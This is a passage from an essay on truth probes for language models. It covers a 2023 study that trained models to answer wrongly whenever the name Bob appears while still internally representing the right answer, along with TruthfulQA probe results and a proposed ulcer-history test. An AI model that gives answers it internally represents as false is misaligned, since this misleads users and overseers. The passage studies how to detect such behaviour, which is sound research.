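Another experiment from 2023 was more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They fitted probes on prompts without Bob and applied them to prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a model's truthful and untruthful answers, so the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But the researchers knew the right answers and had added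 the mistakes themselves in a short period of training. If a misconception runs through the whole training text, a model may not represent the right answer at all.

Gorbett and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA come closer to that case, because many people believe the benchmark's false statements. They adjusted the models' written verdicts so that the models accepted as many claims overall as the probes did. In these verdicts, two models both accepted 21% of the false claims, whereas two probes both accepted only 10%. The vectors evidently contain information separating truth from popular error that the models don't fully use in their verdicts. However, the probes had an advantage over the models because they learned from correctly labelled examples of the same kind. Researchers can supply those labels only for misconceptions that somebody has already corrected.

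Detectors trained on one kind of error also do less well on others. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two probes had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only about 65% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

There is still a good argument that capable models represent both the truth and what people believe. To continue a story in which a man looks for his keys in the wrong drawer, a model has to keep track of where the keys are and where the man thinks they are. It also has to predict both what a believer in astrology will write and what an astronomer will write. Training that rewards correct answers further favors models that distinguish truth from belief. The argument is weaker for beliefs that nearly everyone shares, because the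 training text has few passages where the truth and the belief would lead to different words.

Researchers could test such cases using errors that have since been corrected. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and then two Australian researchers showed that a bacterium causes many of them. Researchers could train a model only on text from before that discovery, fit a truth probe on medical facts that were already settled, and apply it to the claim that bacteria cause ulcers. If the probe classified that claim as true but similar claims about diseases that bacteria don't cause as false, the model would have inferred something from medical texts that the people who wrote them had missed. If the probe classified the ulcer claim as false, either the model had converged on the doctors' error or the probe was detecting what doctors believed, and the result alone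 wouldn't show which.
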